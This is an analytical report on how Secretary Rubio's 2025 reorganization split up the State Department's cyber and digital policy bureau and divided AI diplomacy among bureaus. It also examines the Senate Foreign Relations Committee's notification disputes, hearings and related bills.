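# The Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the 2025 Reorganization of State Department Technology Diplomacy

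## What the 2025 plan did to the State Department's technology offices

In 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio reorganized the State Department's Washington headquarters. He had previously served on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which oversees the department. One of the bureaus he changed most was the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which had opened in April 2022 to run American diplomacy on cybersecurity, telecommunications and the internet. His plan moved its security offices to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats and its digital freedom office to the public diplomacy side of the department. The rest of the bureau went to the Under Secretary for Economic Growth, Energy, and the Environment. The plan also split diplomacy on AI between two under secretaries.

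The committee influences reorganizations like this one mostly through legislation. It drafts authorization bills, which set an agency's structure and powers, while separate appropriations committees handle the agency's funding. It also questions officials at hearings and receives notices and reports from the department. Its members examine the president's nominees for under secretary, all but two of the assistant secretary posts, and head of the cyber bureau, all of which require Senate consent. But the Secretary of State runs the department day to day and can move offices within it, subject to any limits Congress has set by law. In 2025 the committee's chair was Jim Risch, a Republican from Idaho. Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat from New Hampshire, was the ranking member, the most senior member from the minority party.

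### A bureau with its own statute

Rubio's predecessor, Antony Blinken, set up the cyber bureau and the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, which coordinated diplomacy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Nathaniel Fick, the first ambassador-at-large to lead the bureau, oversaw both. Fick told senators at a November 2023 hearing that Blinken aimed to make technology central to American foreign policy (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition*, 2024). He described work that ranged from wireless networks, data centers and undersea cables to synthetic biology and AI, and said his teams also helped partner governments strengthen their cyber defenses.

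The AI work that Fick listed was mostly negotiation with allies. The Group of Seven had just released a code of conduct for AI developers, which drew heavily on voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from leading companies. Fick had attended Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park two weeks earlier, and American officials were discussing shared approaches with Europeans in the US-EU Trade and Technology Council. The work also included some foreign aid. The United States had committed $15 million to projects that apply AI to development goals, and Fick said this had attracted several times as much private investment.

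Risch, then the ranking member, told Fick that Congress had established the bureau partly to lead efforts with allies on common AI standards, joint research, and tougher safeguards for technologies that China might steal or copy. Ben Cardin, the Maryland Democrat who then chaired the committee, wanted the State Department to lead on global AI governance and warned against leaving the subject "to generals without diplomats."

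One deputy assistant secretary in the bureau handled international cyberspace security, with offices for policy and negotiations, for engagement and capacity building abroad, and for threat management. Another deputy assistant secretary ran information and communications policy, with offices for bilateral and regional affairs, for multilateral affairs, and for technology and security policy. The bureau also had a coordinator for digital freedom. The ambassador-at-large who led the bureau reported to the deputy secretary of state, the department's second-ranking official.

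Blinken had created the bureau on his own authority, and a later secretary could have closed it the same way. Congress prevented that in December 2022 with section 9502 of the fiscal 2023 defense authorization act, an annual law to which lawmakers often attach bills on other subjects.

The cyber provisions seem to have come from the committee's own work. In July 2022 Bob Menendez, the New Jersey Democrat who then chaired it, and Risch introduced S. 4653, the *Department of State Authorization Act of 2022* (2022), which the Senate referred to the committee. Title V of the bill, on information security and cyber diplomacy, opened with sections on international cyberspace policy (501), the bureau (502) and a cyberspace strategy (503). Source notes in the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, trace the policy and the strategy to sections 9501 and 9503 of the defense act, so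 the order and final digits match. Congress also kept the bill's name for this part of the defense act, and two of the bureau's statutory duties still refer to "title V" of that act, although the cyber title had by then become title XCV. The wording may differ even where the headings match, but this is good evidence that S. 4653 was the template. Risch, who chaired the committee when Rubio's plan arrived, had therefore co-written the bill behind the bureau's statute.

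Under section 9502 the head of the bureau holds the rank of ambassador and has twenty listed duties. They include:

- serving as the department's principal cyberspace policy official;
- supporting international efforts to deter malicious cyber activity, and coordinating with foreign governments on the response to major incidents;
- building other countries' capacity on cyberspace policy;
- promoting cross-border data flows and technical standards;
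- promoting and protecting human rights on the internet.

Section 9502 does not list AI among the duties of the bureau's head. The closest item is a final catch-all for other matters that the secretary assigns. (A separate provision creates a chief AI officer, but that job concerns the department's own use of AI.) Section 9502 therefore does not prevent a secretary from moving AI diplomacy to another bureau. Cybersecurity is different because Congress assigned those duties to the head of this bureau.

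Congress was more specific about reporting lines. By default, the head reports to the deputy secretary. The secretary may instead have the head report to an under secretary or someone more senior, but must first consult the committee and its House counterpart and send both a report at least 15 days before the change. The report must confirm that the secretary sought the views of other federal agencies and of the department's own offices with cyber responsibilities. It must also justify the new structure and include a plan for how that structure will help the head carry out the duties, "including the security, economic, and human rights aspects of cyber diplomacy."

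The rules set no minimum number of years that the bureau must stay under the deputy secretary. The secretary can move it after consulting the committees, submitting a report and waiting 15 days. The secretary cannot waive the report, and the committees cannot veto the move. An assistant secretary is too junior to supervise the bureau's head under any version of these rules.

### Where each office went

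The State Department set out its plan on May 29, 2025, in notification 25-032, its *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025). The department must formally notify specified committees before it spends money on certain changes. This notification went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the appropriations panels of both chambers. The department wanted to reorganize more than 300 domestic bureaus and offices by July 1 and cut up to 3,448 of its 18,730 domestic staff, partly through layoffs that later reached the technology offices.

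The table below combines the notification's summary with its charts and its office-by-office list.

| Office | Where it was | Where the plan put it |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the cyber bureau | Under the deputy secretary of state | Under the Under Secretary for Economic Growth |
| Global Policy, Plans and Negotiations | Cyber bureau (security) | Bureau of Emerging Threats |
| International Engagement and Capacity Building | Cyber bureau (security) | Bureau of Emerging Threats |
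| Threat Management and Operational Coordination | Cyber bureau (security) | Bureau of Emerging Threats |
| Bilateral and Regional Affairs; Multilateral Affairs; Technology and Security Policy | Cyber bureau (communications policy) | One merged office in the cyber bureau |
| Coordinator for Digital Freedom | Cyber bureau | Policy and planning office of the Under Secretary for Public Diplomacy |
| Emerging-technology envoy's office | Under the Secretary of State | Abolished, functions to the cyber bureau |
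| Science and Technology Adviser | Under the Under Secretary for Economic Growth | Abolished, functions to the cyber bureau |
| Science and Technology Cooperation | Oceans, environment and science bureau | Abolished, functions to the cyber bureau |
| Emerging Security Challenges | Arms control bureau | Bureau of Emerging Threats, with some work going to a merged arms control and nonproliferation bureau |

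The Bureau of Emerging Threats reports to the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security, so the cyber bureau's entire security wing moved to a different chain of command. The department abolished the deputy assistant secretary post overseeing the three security offices. It also consolidated communications policy into a single Office of Bilateral and Multilateral Affairs and moved press and administrative work to offices that serve several bureaus.

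In return, the cyber bureau gained the work of the envoy's office and the two science offices, under a new deputy assistant secretary for critical and emerging technologies. The bureau's proposed organization chart has one office for emerging and critical technology policy, one for investment, innovation and cooperation in science and technology, one for bilateral and multilateral affairs, and none for cybersecurity.

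The cyber bureau also lost a net $15.4 million in operating funds, according to the department's full-year estimates for salaries and related costs, which removed $19.5 million and put back $4.1 million. The Bureau of Emerging Threats got $11.1 million. That amount exactly matches a reduction listed for the old arms control bureau, so it is weak evidence of how much of the cyber bureau's money moved with its offices.

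The documents are inconsistent in places. One page of the summary moves the scientific cooperation office's work to the cyber bureau, but the next page keeps it with other offices in the oceans and science bureau. The chart for the Bureau of Emerging Threats is headed "Bureau of Emerging Technology," and the new deputy for critical and emerging technologies is missing from the cyber bureau's chart. These are probably drafting mistakes in a very long file, but they all concern who would handle emerging technology.

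### Two homes for AI

In 2023 Fick could answer the committee's questions about AI diplomacy on behalf of both the cyber bureau and the envoy's office. Rubio's plan split the subject between two bureaus. In its notification, the State Department treated AI as a security threat and promised the Bureau of Emerging Threats specialist teams for AI, engineered bioweapons, autonomous weapons, and the military use of space. The envoy's office, including its AI work, moved to the cyber bureau, which reports to an under secretary whose main concerns are trade and business.

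Neither the summary nor the department's separate report on the cyber bureau defined the boundary between the two bureaus' work. Talks on autonomous weapons clearly belong with Emerging Threats, and promoting American AI products abroad clearly belongs on the economic side. The work that Fick described in 2023 is harder to place. The Bletchley Park summit was about the safety of a technology that private companies were building and selling, and the Group of Seven, in its code, asked those companies to manage the technology's risks. Under the plan, either bureau could reasonably claim responsibility for both the summit and the code.

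No single office had ever handled all of the department's AI policy. Before 2025, the arms control side had an office for protecting critical technology, which the plan kept there and renamed the Office of Countering Technological Competition. Separate officials handled the department's internal use of AI, and the plan moved their work to the information technology bureau. The reorganization eliminated a post from which one ambassador could deal with the security and economic sides of technology together.

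### The department's reasons and the experts' objection

The State Department argued that its domestic offices had multiplied over 25 years and that too many had "unclear, overlapping, or duplicative mandates" that kept it from responding quickly to crises. It particularly targeted special envoys who reported directly to the secretary, and gave the emerging-technology envoy's office as an example of one to fold into a larger bureau. It also argued that the same under secretary should manage economic and commercial issues and the science and technology work closely tied to them.

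The department's report on the cyber bureau's new reporting line, attached to the notification, argues that the bureau should work alongside trade officials because it promotes American technology companies and standards abroad. The department wrote that the change would "elevate" the bureau's central functions, although reporting to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary is a step down.

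Duplication is a fair reason for merging the envoy's office and the two science offices into the cyber bureau. Their subjects overlapped, and Fick had already run the bureau and the envoy's office together. It is a much weaker reason for dividing the cyber bureau, because that split one organization's work among three under secretaries. The department relied on a different principle for the security offices, that most defense and national security functions should sit together under the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security. Moving the digital freedom work had at least some legal basis, because Congress had already given the Under Secretary for Public Diplomacy a duty to support internet freedom. But the head of the cyber bureau kept statutory duties to protect human rights online, deter cyber threats and build foreign capacity, and the staff who did that work would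 now report to someone else.

The report on the reporting line barely addresses this problem. It is mostly about commerce and covers the rest in one sentence about "certain functions" moving to other parts of the department. Senators had to read the main notification to learn that these functions were the security offices and digital freedom.

Outside experts concentrated on the split. Christopher Painter, once the department's coordinator for cyber issues, and Adam Segal, a specialist in technology policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that cybersecurity and digital policy depend on each other. (The list of offices to abolish still included Painter's old one, the Office of the Coordinator for Cyber Issues.)

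Wireless networks, one of the subjects on Fick's list, are an example. When a foreign government chooses a supplier for its mobile network, American diplomats have a commercial interest in the choice and also a security interest, because the supplier may be able to spy through the equipment or shut it down. In the old bureau, the officials responsible for each interest had the same boss, who could settle on one message. After the split, a serious disagreement between them would have to go up through two under secretaries, and only the deputy secretary or the secretary could decide it.

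To the extent that the department replied, it said the cyber bureau would coordinate better with other offices under the direction of the Under Secretary for Economic Growth. That may prove true, since former colleagues can still talk to each other and cyber security staff might get more attention from an under secretary whose whole job is security. But Painter and Segal had the stronger argument about the plan as written, because the department named no joint body and no rule for deciding which bureau leads on a shared subject, and the Under Secretary for Economic Growth has no authority over the Bureau of Emerging Threats.

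## The dispute over notifying and consulting the committee

The State Department could not lawfully spend money on Rubio's plan until it had notified Congress and consulted several committees. Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee accused the department of ignoring the law. Rubio said he had given formal notice and had changed the plan after hearing from lawmakers. Both sides were partly right, largely because the law requires much less of a secretary than the Democrats wanted.

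### What the department owed the committee

The department cited three provisions in its May 29 notification. The oldest, section 34 of the State Department Basic Authorities Act, is permanent law. Gill (2021), in *Congressional Oversight of the State Department*, traces it to 1983, when lawmakers worried that the department was shifting money into new or controversial programs, sometimes without informing them. The other two, sections 7015 and 7063, come from the fiscal 2024 appropriations act, whose terms Congress extended through fiscal 2025.

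| Provision | What the department must do | Which committees |
|---|---|---|
| Section 34 | Give 15 days' notice before redirecting funds to reorganize offices or relocate staff | Senate Foreign Relations, House Foreign Affairs, both Appropriations Committees |
| Section 7015 | Give 15 days' notice before spending money to create, close, reorganize, downsize or rename offices, unless it has already justified the change | Both Appropriations Committees |
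| Section 7063 | Consult before carrying out a reorganization, and give notice with a detailed justification | Consultation with all four committees, notice to the Appropriations Committees |

The Foreign Relations Committee's right to notice therefore rests on section 34. The U.S. Code's *Reprograming of funds; notice requirements* allows one exception, for a substantial risk to human health or welfare, and even then the secretary must notify the committees within three days of acting. The right to be consulted rests on section 7063, in which Congress required consultation with the "appropriate congressional committees," a term the act defines to include Foreign Relations. It also covers workforce cuts, so it applied to the layoffs as well as the new organization chart.

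To notify a committee, the department sends it a document and waits 15 days. Consultation implies a discussion early enough to affect the outcome, but the 2024 act's list of definitions omits the term. Congress was clearer in the explanatory statement for a similar provision in 2018, which, Gill reports, described prior consultation as "predecisional" and said the Appropriations Committees would have a meaningful opportunity to offer facts and opinions. That statement helps show what lawmakers have meant by consultation, though it accompanied a different year's law and did not mention the Foreign Relations Committee.

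None of the three provisions requires the committee's approval. On April 2, 2025, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, introduced the *Defending American Diplomacy Act* (2025), which would have blocked any reorganization of the department that Congress had not specifically authorized by statute.

### Whether a hold is binding

Lawmakers can also respond to a notification by placing a hold, which means they object and ask the department not to proceed until it has answered their concerns. The Congressional Research Service report *U.S. Foreign Assistance* (2020) describes holds as a way to delay spending while a committee confers with the agency, which may then offer more justification or adjust the funding.

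After the 15 days, agencies honor holds by custom. In the executive branch's view, which the Office of Management and Budget (2020), the White House budget office, gave in a letter to congressional auditors, agencies have no legal obligation to respect a hold beyond the statutory period. The office relied on two Supreme Court decisions, *INS v. Chadha* and *Bowsher v. Synar*, that limit Congress's power to control how the executive carries out a law. In *Chadha*, the Court held that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision through one chamber alone, so a single committee or senator has an even weaker claim to a veto.

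The budget office wrote the letter to defend its own delay of military aid to Ukraine, but its reading of the law on this point is sound, and its figures show how strong the custom used to be. It counted at least 115 holds on foreign aid in fiscal 2017 that ran ten days or more past the notice period. These holds affected more than $6.7 billion, and one lasted 321 days. The office explained that agencies generally complied because they knew Congress controlled their funding.

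That restraint depends on an administration caring about the consequences. Arms sales have a similar system of informal holds. The Stimson Center, a think tank, has criticized the president for defying a hold that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had placed on transfers to the United Arab Emirates.

### From the April letter to the July layoffs

All ten Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee wrote to Rubio on April 8, two weeks before he published his plan. Their letter (Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen, 2025) was mainly about the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID). On March 28 the department had notified Congress that it intended to absorb USAID. The senators called this unconstitutional because Congress had established the agency by statute.

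They also objected to press reports that the administration might close dozens of embassies and consulates and cut a fifth of the department's workforce. They cited all three provisions and demanded that Rubio testify before any such plan was carried out. The letter does not mention the cyber bureau, the emerging-technology envoy's office or AI. It is evidence that the committee's Democrats asked early for consultation on a broad restructuring, but not that they objected to what Rubio later did with the technology offices.

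Rubio announced the reorganization on April 22 and published a proposed organization chart. The department promised to make the changes "methodically over the next several months," according to NAFSA (2025), an association for international education.

The best-known complaint about the announcement came from House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats (2025), who wrote in a May 16 letter that the department had told their committee about the plan only 20 minutes before posting it. Officials briefed the committee's staff on April 28 but could not explain how they had chosen the cuts, and more than two weeks later they had still not answered written questions. The letter does not mention how much notice the Senate committee received.

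The department's formal notification followed on May 29 and set a July 1 target for finishing the work. The plan had grown since April, when the department told the House committee that it would eliminate 132 offices and move 138 others. The May version affected more than 300 bureaus and offices, although that figure may include kinds of change that the April numbers left out. An Associated Press report in the Star Tribune noted that the planned cut in domestic staff had risen from 15% to 18%. The increase added roughly 600 jobs to the cut.

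A federal judge in California had blocked mass layoffs at the State Department and other agencies until the Supreme Court lifted the order on July 8. The justices thought the government would probably succeed in defending the president's general instruction that agencies plan large cuts. They took no position on whether any particular agency's plan was lawful, so the ruling did not settle whether Rubio had properly consulted Congress.

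On July 11 the department laid off more than 1,350 people through a reduction in force, the government's formal procedure for abolishing jobs. Including voluntary departures, it had reportedly lost around 3,000 employees by the end of the month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State* (2025).

### Did the department ignore the law?

Five days after the layoffs, Shaheen said at a hearing that the department had "moved forward despite congressional holds" and ignored the laws Congress had set out. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee published her speech as *Ranking Member Shaheen Opening Remarks at Hearing on State Department Reforms*.

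The evidence favors the department on the question of notice. It sent the notification to all four committees named in the law, and the 15-day period ended on June 13, four weeks before the layoffs. One timely notification can satisfy section 34, although Shaheen and Meeks made a reasonable demand for more oversight when they responded in May that they "in no way believe one notification is enough."

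She did not say in her speech who had placed the holds or which parts of the plan they covered. If the department overrode them, it broke with a custom that had given individual lawmakers bargaining power, but it violated a statute only if it also skipped a step that the law requires.

The Democrats' best argument about the reorganization concerns consultation. If consulting means asking before deciding, publishing a finished chart after 20 minutes' warning to the House committee was a poor way to begin. The department can answer that section 7063 bars it only from implementing a plan without consultation, and that it had more than five weeks between the announcement and the formal notice to hear objections.

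Rubio also said that his revisions reflected feedback from lawmakers and longtime employees, and Roll Call's *Rubio revises State Department overhaul plan amid Democratic blowback* offers some support for this. Democrats had complained that the April plan downgraded foreign aid, and the May plan added a post at under secretary level to oversee it. Foreign aid groups cautiously welcomed the change. This is evidence that Rubio listened on foreign aid, but the revisions that Roll Call described did not concern the cyber bureau, and the larger staff cut went against what Democrats had asked for.

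The department appears to have given proper notice and consulted enough to have a legal defense, but its consultation fell well short of what Congress described in 2018. The accusation of lawbreaking is much stronger for USAID. In their May statement, Shaheen and Meeks said that the gutting of foreign assistance had violated federal law and the Constitution. Later complaints about "the laws" tended to confuse the two disputes.

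Events in 2017 suggest that these rules work only when Congress is willing to enforce them. Rex Tillerson, then secretary of state, began a "Redesign" of the department that many lawmakers feared would lead to deep cuts and a merger with USAID. Congress responded with consultation and notice requirements much like those in section 7063. Gill reports that Tillerson's final program was modest, and that some observers attributed this to opposition in Congress. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2017 and 2025, so neither the legal text nor party control explains the different result. Tillerson faced broad resistance in Congress, and an administration has more reason to consult when it expects members of its own party to withhold money or pass restrictions.

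### What notice could and could not do for the cyber bureau

Most of what Rubio did to the technology offices required only notice and consultation. Section 9502, the cyber bureau's statute, does not reserve particular offices for the bureau, so Rubio could move the three cybersecurity offices to the Bureau of Emerging Threats without a new law. He could also close the emerging-technology envoy's office, which the department treated as one of the "non-statutory" offices that a secretary may abolish.

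Moving the ambassador to the Under Secretary for Economic Growth also triggered section 9502's separate requirement for a report and consultation. The report attached to the May 29 notification satisfied the 15-day waiting requirement, but the department still had to consult the Foreign Relations Committee and its House counterpart. Committee Democrats could have pressed this precise legal point, but Shaheen did not raise it in her July remarks.

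Under the State Department's plan, the ambassador for global health security and the head of the sanctions office would answer to the Under Secretary for Economic Growth on routine matters but continue to report directly to the secretary on their statutory functions. The plan gave the cyber ambassador no such dual reporting line, presumably because section 9502 allows a secretary to move the whole post under an under secretary. This difference suggests that the department was checking its plan against the statutes, at least where they set reporting lines.

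Rubio could not abolish the ambassador's post or remove its statutory duties without an act of Congress, however much notice he gave, and on paper he did neither. Section 9502 does not forbid moving the staff who support those duties, though a senator could fairly argue that doing so undermines the law. If the committee found the department's justification inadequate, it would have to seek a stricter law or persuade the appropriators to restrict funding.

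The same freedom makes the changes easy to undo, since a later secretary could return the security offices to the cyber bureau by giving notice and consulting again. Rubio acknowledged the general point in May, when he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that putting the reorganization into law would make it "enduring and permanent."

### The Democrats' workforce bill

Shaheen announced the Protecting America's Diplomatic Workforce Act on July 1, the department's target date for completing the reorganization. The other nine Democrats on the committee joined her. According to The Hill's *Top Democrat unveils bill requiring State Department layoff notice*, the bill would apply to any reduction in force affecting more than 50 employees at the State Department, USAID, the Peace Corps and several other foreign affairs agencies.

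At least 20 days before such a layoff, the agency would have to send the Senate Foreign Relations and House Foreign Affairs committees its detailed reasons and an assessment of the effects. Shaheen said the assessment would include the impact on national security. Employees would get 120 days' notice where possible and never less than 60. The agency would have to choose which Foreign Service officers to lay off based mainly on their performance and past rankings by promotion boards.

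The department had revised the Foreign Affairs Manual, its internal rulebook, as it prepared for the reorganization. The bill would also require the department to notify the two committees at least 30 days before changing the manual, according to Talcott (2025) in *Democrats press for more notice on State layoffs*.

These rules would have given the committee more information and staff more time, but the department would still have made the final decision on layoffs. The layoff provisions would not have stopped Rubio from splitting up the cyber bureau, since he could move offices without dismissing more than 50 people.

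The Hill described the bill as unlikely to advance in a Republican-controlled Senate, and it had not become law when the department laid off staff ten days later. The Congressional Research Service's late-September overview of State Department legislation discussed a package of House bills but did not mention this one.

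## What Republican and Democratic senators said and legislated

The most detailed public examination of the cyber bureau's breakup was a House subcommittee hearing one week after Rubio announced his plan. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned Rubio in May and Michael Rigas, his deputy for management, in July, but mostly about foreign aid, layoffs and the reorganization as a whole. Risch told Rigas that the department's work on science, technology and cyber needed to be reworked. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, complained about the loss of cybersecurity specialists. But the State Department bill that Risch and Shaheen proposed together in September contained no provision to reunite the bureau.

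### The House hearing on the cyber bureau

On April 29 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's subcommittee on Europe held a hearing, *Shaping the Future of Cyber Diplomacy* (2025), on renewing the bureau's authorization. All three witnesses wanted the bureau's security and economic work to stay together. None of them worked for the State Department. The subcommittee's chair, Keith Self, a Texas Republican, said this was because the Senate had not yet confirmed many of the administration's officials.

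Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, said the plan appeared to endanger the department's cybersecurity work and contradict Congress's instructions. She used undersea cables to show why the two kinds of work belong together. Technology companies prefer to connect large population centers, where the customers are, but the bureau could combine a little American aid with money from willing allies to get cables built where the US military needs secure communications.

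Theodore Nemeroff, who had worked on cyber issues at the National Security Council before co-founding the company Verific AI, gave Costa Rica as another example. The bureau's help in recovering from a ransomware attack in 2022 led to closer cooperation with the country on telecommunications. Latesha Love-Grayer of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, added that Costa Rica's later reforms had made Intel confident enough to invest $1.2 billion there. The case is good evidence that security aid can bring commercial benefits, but weaker evidence that one bureau has to manage both, since two bureaus that cooperated well might have achieved the same result.

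Nemeroff also argued that the cables, data centers and mobile networks a country buys now will influence which AI systems it uses later, and that American companies face cheap, open competitors such as China's DeepSeek. He wanted security built into data centers from the start, so that foreign governments could not steal the AI models inside. Rubio's plan would put the promotion of data centers and the expertise to secure them in different bureaus.

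Among the witnesses, Fixler thought the bureau's place in the hierarchy mattered less than keeping the bureau whole, and Nemeroff could accept having it report to either under secretary if that person cared about the entire mission. Love-Grayer, who was more worried, said that reporting to the deputy secretary had helped the ambassador win support across the department, and that moving the bureau to the economic or arms control side would signal which part of its work took priority.

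Love-Grayer's evidence also gave the administration some support, because GAO had found the overlap that Rubio complained about. The cyber bureau shared subjects with the bureaus for human rights and for law enforcement, and the three had trouble agreeing on who should lead. The first Trump administration had also wanted a narrower cybersecurity bureau and notified Congress of the plan in 2019. GAO criticized that plan because the department had not involved other agencies or shown that it had used evidence to design the bureau.

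Democrats on the subcommittee criticized the split. Gabe Amo of Rhode Island said the plan "breaks CDP" (the bureau) and would create the redundant mandates that Rubio said he wanted to remove. William Keating of Massachusetts, the ranking member, worried that separate offices would respond too slowly to attacks, and expected AI to make the problem worse.

Self took no position on the split. He praised the bureau's work in Costa Rica and the Pacific but questioned how much authority it had, because the department had agreed to a United Nations cybercrime treaty against the bureau's recommendations. When he asked the witnesses what Congress should do, he warned them that the bureau was "probably not going to stay under the deputy secretary."

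### Rubio and Rigas before the Senate committee

Three weeks later Rubio defended the reorganization before his former colleagues on the Foreign Relations Committee. In his *Statement Before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations* (2025), he promised diplomats "clear responsibilities and chains of command" and a department that would "speak with one voice." For cyber policy, the split worked against both promises, and his prepared statement did not mention the cyber bureau or AI diplomacy.

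According to Roll Call's *Rubio defends State Department reorganization in Hill testimony*, Rubio told senators that the National Security Council and other agencies had pushed the department out of the center of foreign policy. He wanted regional bureaus and embassies to make more of the decisions. Nemeroff had raised a related problem in the House, where he said that because the department organizes so much of its work by region, a subject like cybersecurity needs senior officials who can make it a priority everywhere.

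AI came up at the May hearing in connection with electricity. Schonhardt (2025) reported in *US needs 'to be at the table' to determine energy's future* that Rubio expected American climate diplomacy to shift toward energy production, partly to meet AI's growing demand for power. This did not settle which bureau would negotiate with other governments about AI itself.

The committee held another hearing on the reorganization on July 16, five days after the layoffs, with Rigas as the only witness. Rigas (2025), presenting the administration's case in *Reforming the State Department to Compete in the 21st Century*, said the department had over 1,500 domestic office units and that a decision might need clearance from a dozen or more offices before reaching a senior official. He said the reorganization would merge, eliminate or streamline nearly 45 percent of the domestic offices.

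These figures are hard to reconcile because 45 percent of 1,500 is 675, more than twice the roughly 300 bureaus and offices in the May notification. Rigas probably calculated the percentage from a smaller total that excluded units within offices. His evidence still supports the general complaint about slow clearances, but it does not show that any particular office was unnecessary.

He also asked for $28.5 billion for fiscal 2026, 48 percent less than the year before. Congress seems to have rejected most of that cut. *Amid War in Iran and Funding Ukraine, Rubio Tells Congress* (McKinnon, 2026) put the enacted amount at $51.1 billion, although the two totals may not cover exactly the same accounts.

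Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, supported Rigas with two organization charts, one from 2000 and one from the end of the Biden administration. In a Dailymotion clip of their exchange, he counted 16 additional bureaus and offices and suggested they were a sign of bloat. Rigas replied that the department creates an office for the "issue of the day" and then keeps it after the problem becomes less urgent.

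That is a poor description of the cyber bureau, which was only three years old. Even Self, a Republican who was open to moving the bureau, thought the threat was growing; he had opened the House hearing with a list of recent Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure and telecommunications. Rigas also repeated the department's argument about duplication, citing three separate sanctions offices.

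Democrats spent much of the hearing on how the department had chosen whom to dismiss. According to Gawel (2025), in *Democrats demand answers on how US State Department firings went down*, Rigas answered that if the department combined three offices with 75 employees into one with 25 positions, staff would compete for those positions on skills, experience, length of service and veterans' preference. Shaheen wanted to know whether anyone had assessed the expertise the department was losing. She was concerned that people had lost their jobs because of where they happened to be working.

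Coons came closest to discussing the cyber bureau when he said the department had lost "huge talent" in the layoffs, including specialists in cybersecurity and in countering China. But he was criticizing a rushed selection process, and the department could have lost those specialists whether or not it split the bureau. Neither Gawel's account nor the Ricketts clip includes any exchange about the split or about responsibility for AI diplomacy.

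### Risch's support and his reservation

Risch backed Rubio from the beginning. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chairman Risch Statement on State Department Reorganization Plans*, released in April, he said the plan would return the department to its core mission. He added that Rubio had clearly used ideas from senators, but did not say which ones.

By July Risch was a little more critical. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Risch Opening Statement at State Department Reform Hearing*, he called the plan "a good start and sorely needed." He hoped that layoffs would focus on performance and that the department would keep its best people. He was still concerned about the office of the sanctions coordinator and the "role of science, tech, and cyber at the State Department," both of which he said "are not focused properly and need to be reworked."

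This was an unusual criticism from the plan's most important Senate supporter, and it came after the department had sent Congress its detailed proposal. Risch did not say what he wanted instead. He may have disliked seeing the bureau's work divided, since he had helped write the bill behind its statute. He may also have wanted a smaller bureau that concentrated on China, which would fit the complaint that its work lacked focus equally well.

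Risch did not repeat the concern in his opening remarks when Rubio returned to the committee on June 2, 2026. He said the reorganization had been "executed quite well," according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chairman Risch Opening Statement at Rubio Budget Hearing*. His public statements do not show whether the department had satisfied him in private or he had decided that the issue was not worth a public disagreement with a Republican secretary.

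### The Democrats' case about China

Shaheen said in July that she supported "reform and modernization" and thought most of the committee did too. Apart from the legal complaint about consultation, her main objection was that the United States was cutting its diplomacy while China expanded its own. WBHM's *Marco Rubio defends foreign affairs cuts and Trump's Russia talks* reported that at the May hearing she had contrasted the administration's cuts with an 8.4% increase in China's proposed diplomatic budget.

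She developed the argument in July, when she called the layoffs "a gift to our adversaries like China and Russia." She told Rigas that China had 278 diplomatic missions and had recently opened three consulates in France. She listed American jobs that the layoffs had affected, including public affairs work in Ukraine to answer Russian disinformation and chemical weapons expertise for Syria. She also criticized the elimination of the human rights bureau, but she did not mention the cyber bureau or AI.

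She was probably wrong to say that the administration was cutting the diplomatic budget by more than 80 percent. Rigas requested a 48 percent cut to the department's whole budget. In May she had used a similar figure, 83 percent, for proposed cuts to foreign programs, and she may have confused the two. Her broader argument does not depend on the larger number, since a 48 percent cut would still have been very large.

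The committee's Democratic staff expanded on this argument in two reports. In the first, published in July 2025 after months of travel and research, they argued, in The Japan Times's summary, that China was extending its diplomatic reach while the United States pulled back. On technology, they focused on funding cuts at research institutions and the United States' declining appeal to foreign talent, according to their March 2026 follow-up.

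That second minority report, from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026), has chapters on economic competition, diplomatic tools, alliances and international organizations, but none of its headings refers to the cyber bureau or AI diplomacy. The technology section begins with President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, which the staff considered a serious mistake. They also warned that visa restrictions and science cuts had caused shortages of cyber workers. A government could reverse all of these policies and still have no single State Department official in charge of cyber and AI negotiations.

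In the executive summary, the staff contrasted American withdrawals from international organizations with China's hosting of the 2027 World Radio Conference, where governments revise international telecommunications rules. The conference is relevant to the cyber bureau's work, and the staff could also have used it to ask whether the reorganized bureau had enough people to negotiate those rules.

Committee Democrats strongly opposed the reorganization as a whole but said very little publicly about what it did to technology diplomacy. They already had a strong argument about the cyber bureau from the House hearing, and it suited their theme of competition with China. They probably gave it less attention because the closure of USAID and the layoffs affected far more people.

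### The bill that Risch and Shaheen filed together

In September 2025 Risch and Shaheen proposed adding a State Department authorization bill to the Senate's annual defense bill. The *Department of State Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, as printed in the Congressional Record, contains a title called "Information Security and Cyber Diplomacy." The 2022 bill used the same heading for the provisions that became the cyber bureau's statute. Most of the new title's six sections concern the department's own technology.

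| Section | What it would do |
|---|---|
| 5301 | Authorize $3 million for a program of data officers in the department's bureaus |
| 5302 | Authorize data officers at embassies and other posts |
| 5303 | Require guidelines for using commercial cloud services overseas |
| 5304 | Require regular reports on the department's technology projects, including AI systems |
| 5305 | Make it US policy to work with allies against the misuse of commercial spyware |
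| 5306 | Require a security review of the US-China science and technology agreement |

Only the last two sections concern relations with other governments. Section 5305 would commit the United States to coordinating with allies on spyware exports and sharing information about abuses, but it does not assign the work to a bureau. The right bureau was unclear after the reorganization, because spyware is a security threat, a commercial product and a danger to journalists and human rights activists, and Rubio had sent those three parts of the old bureau's work to three different under secretaries.

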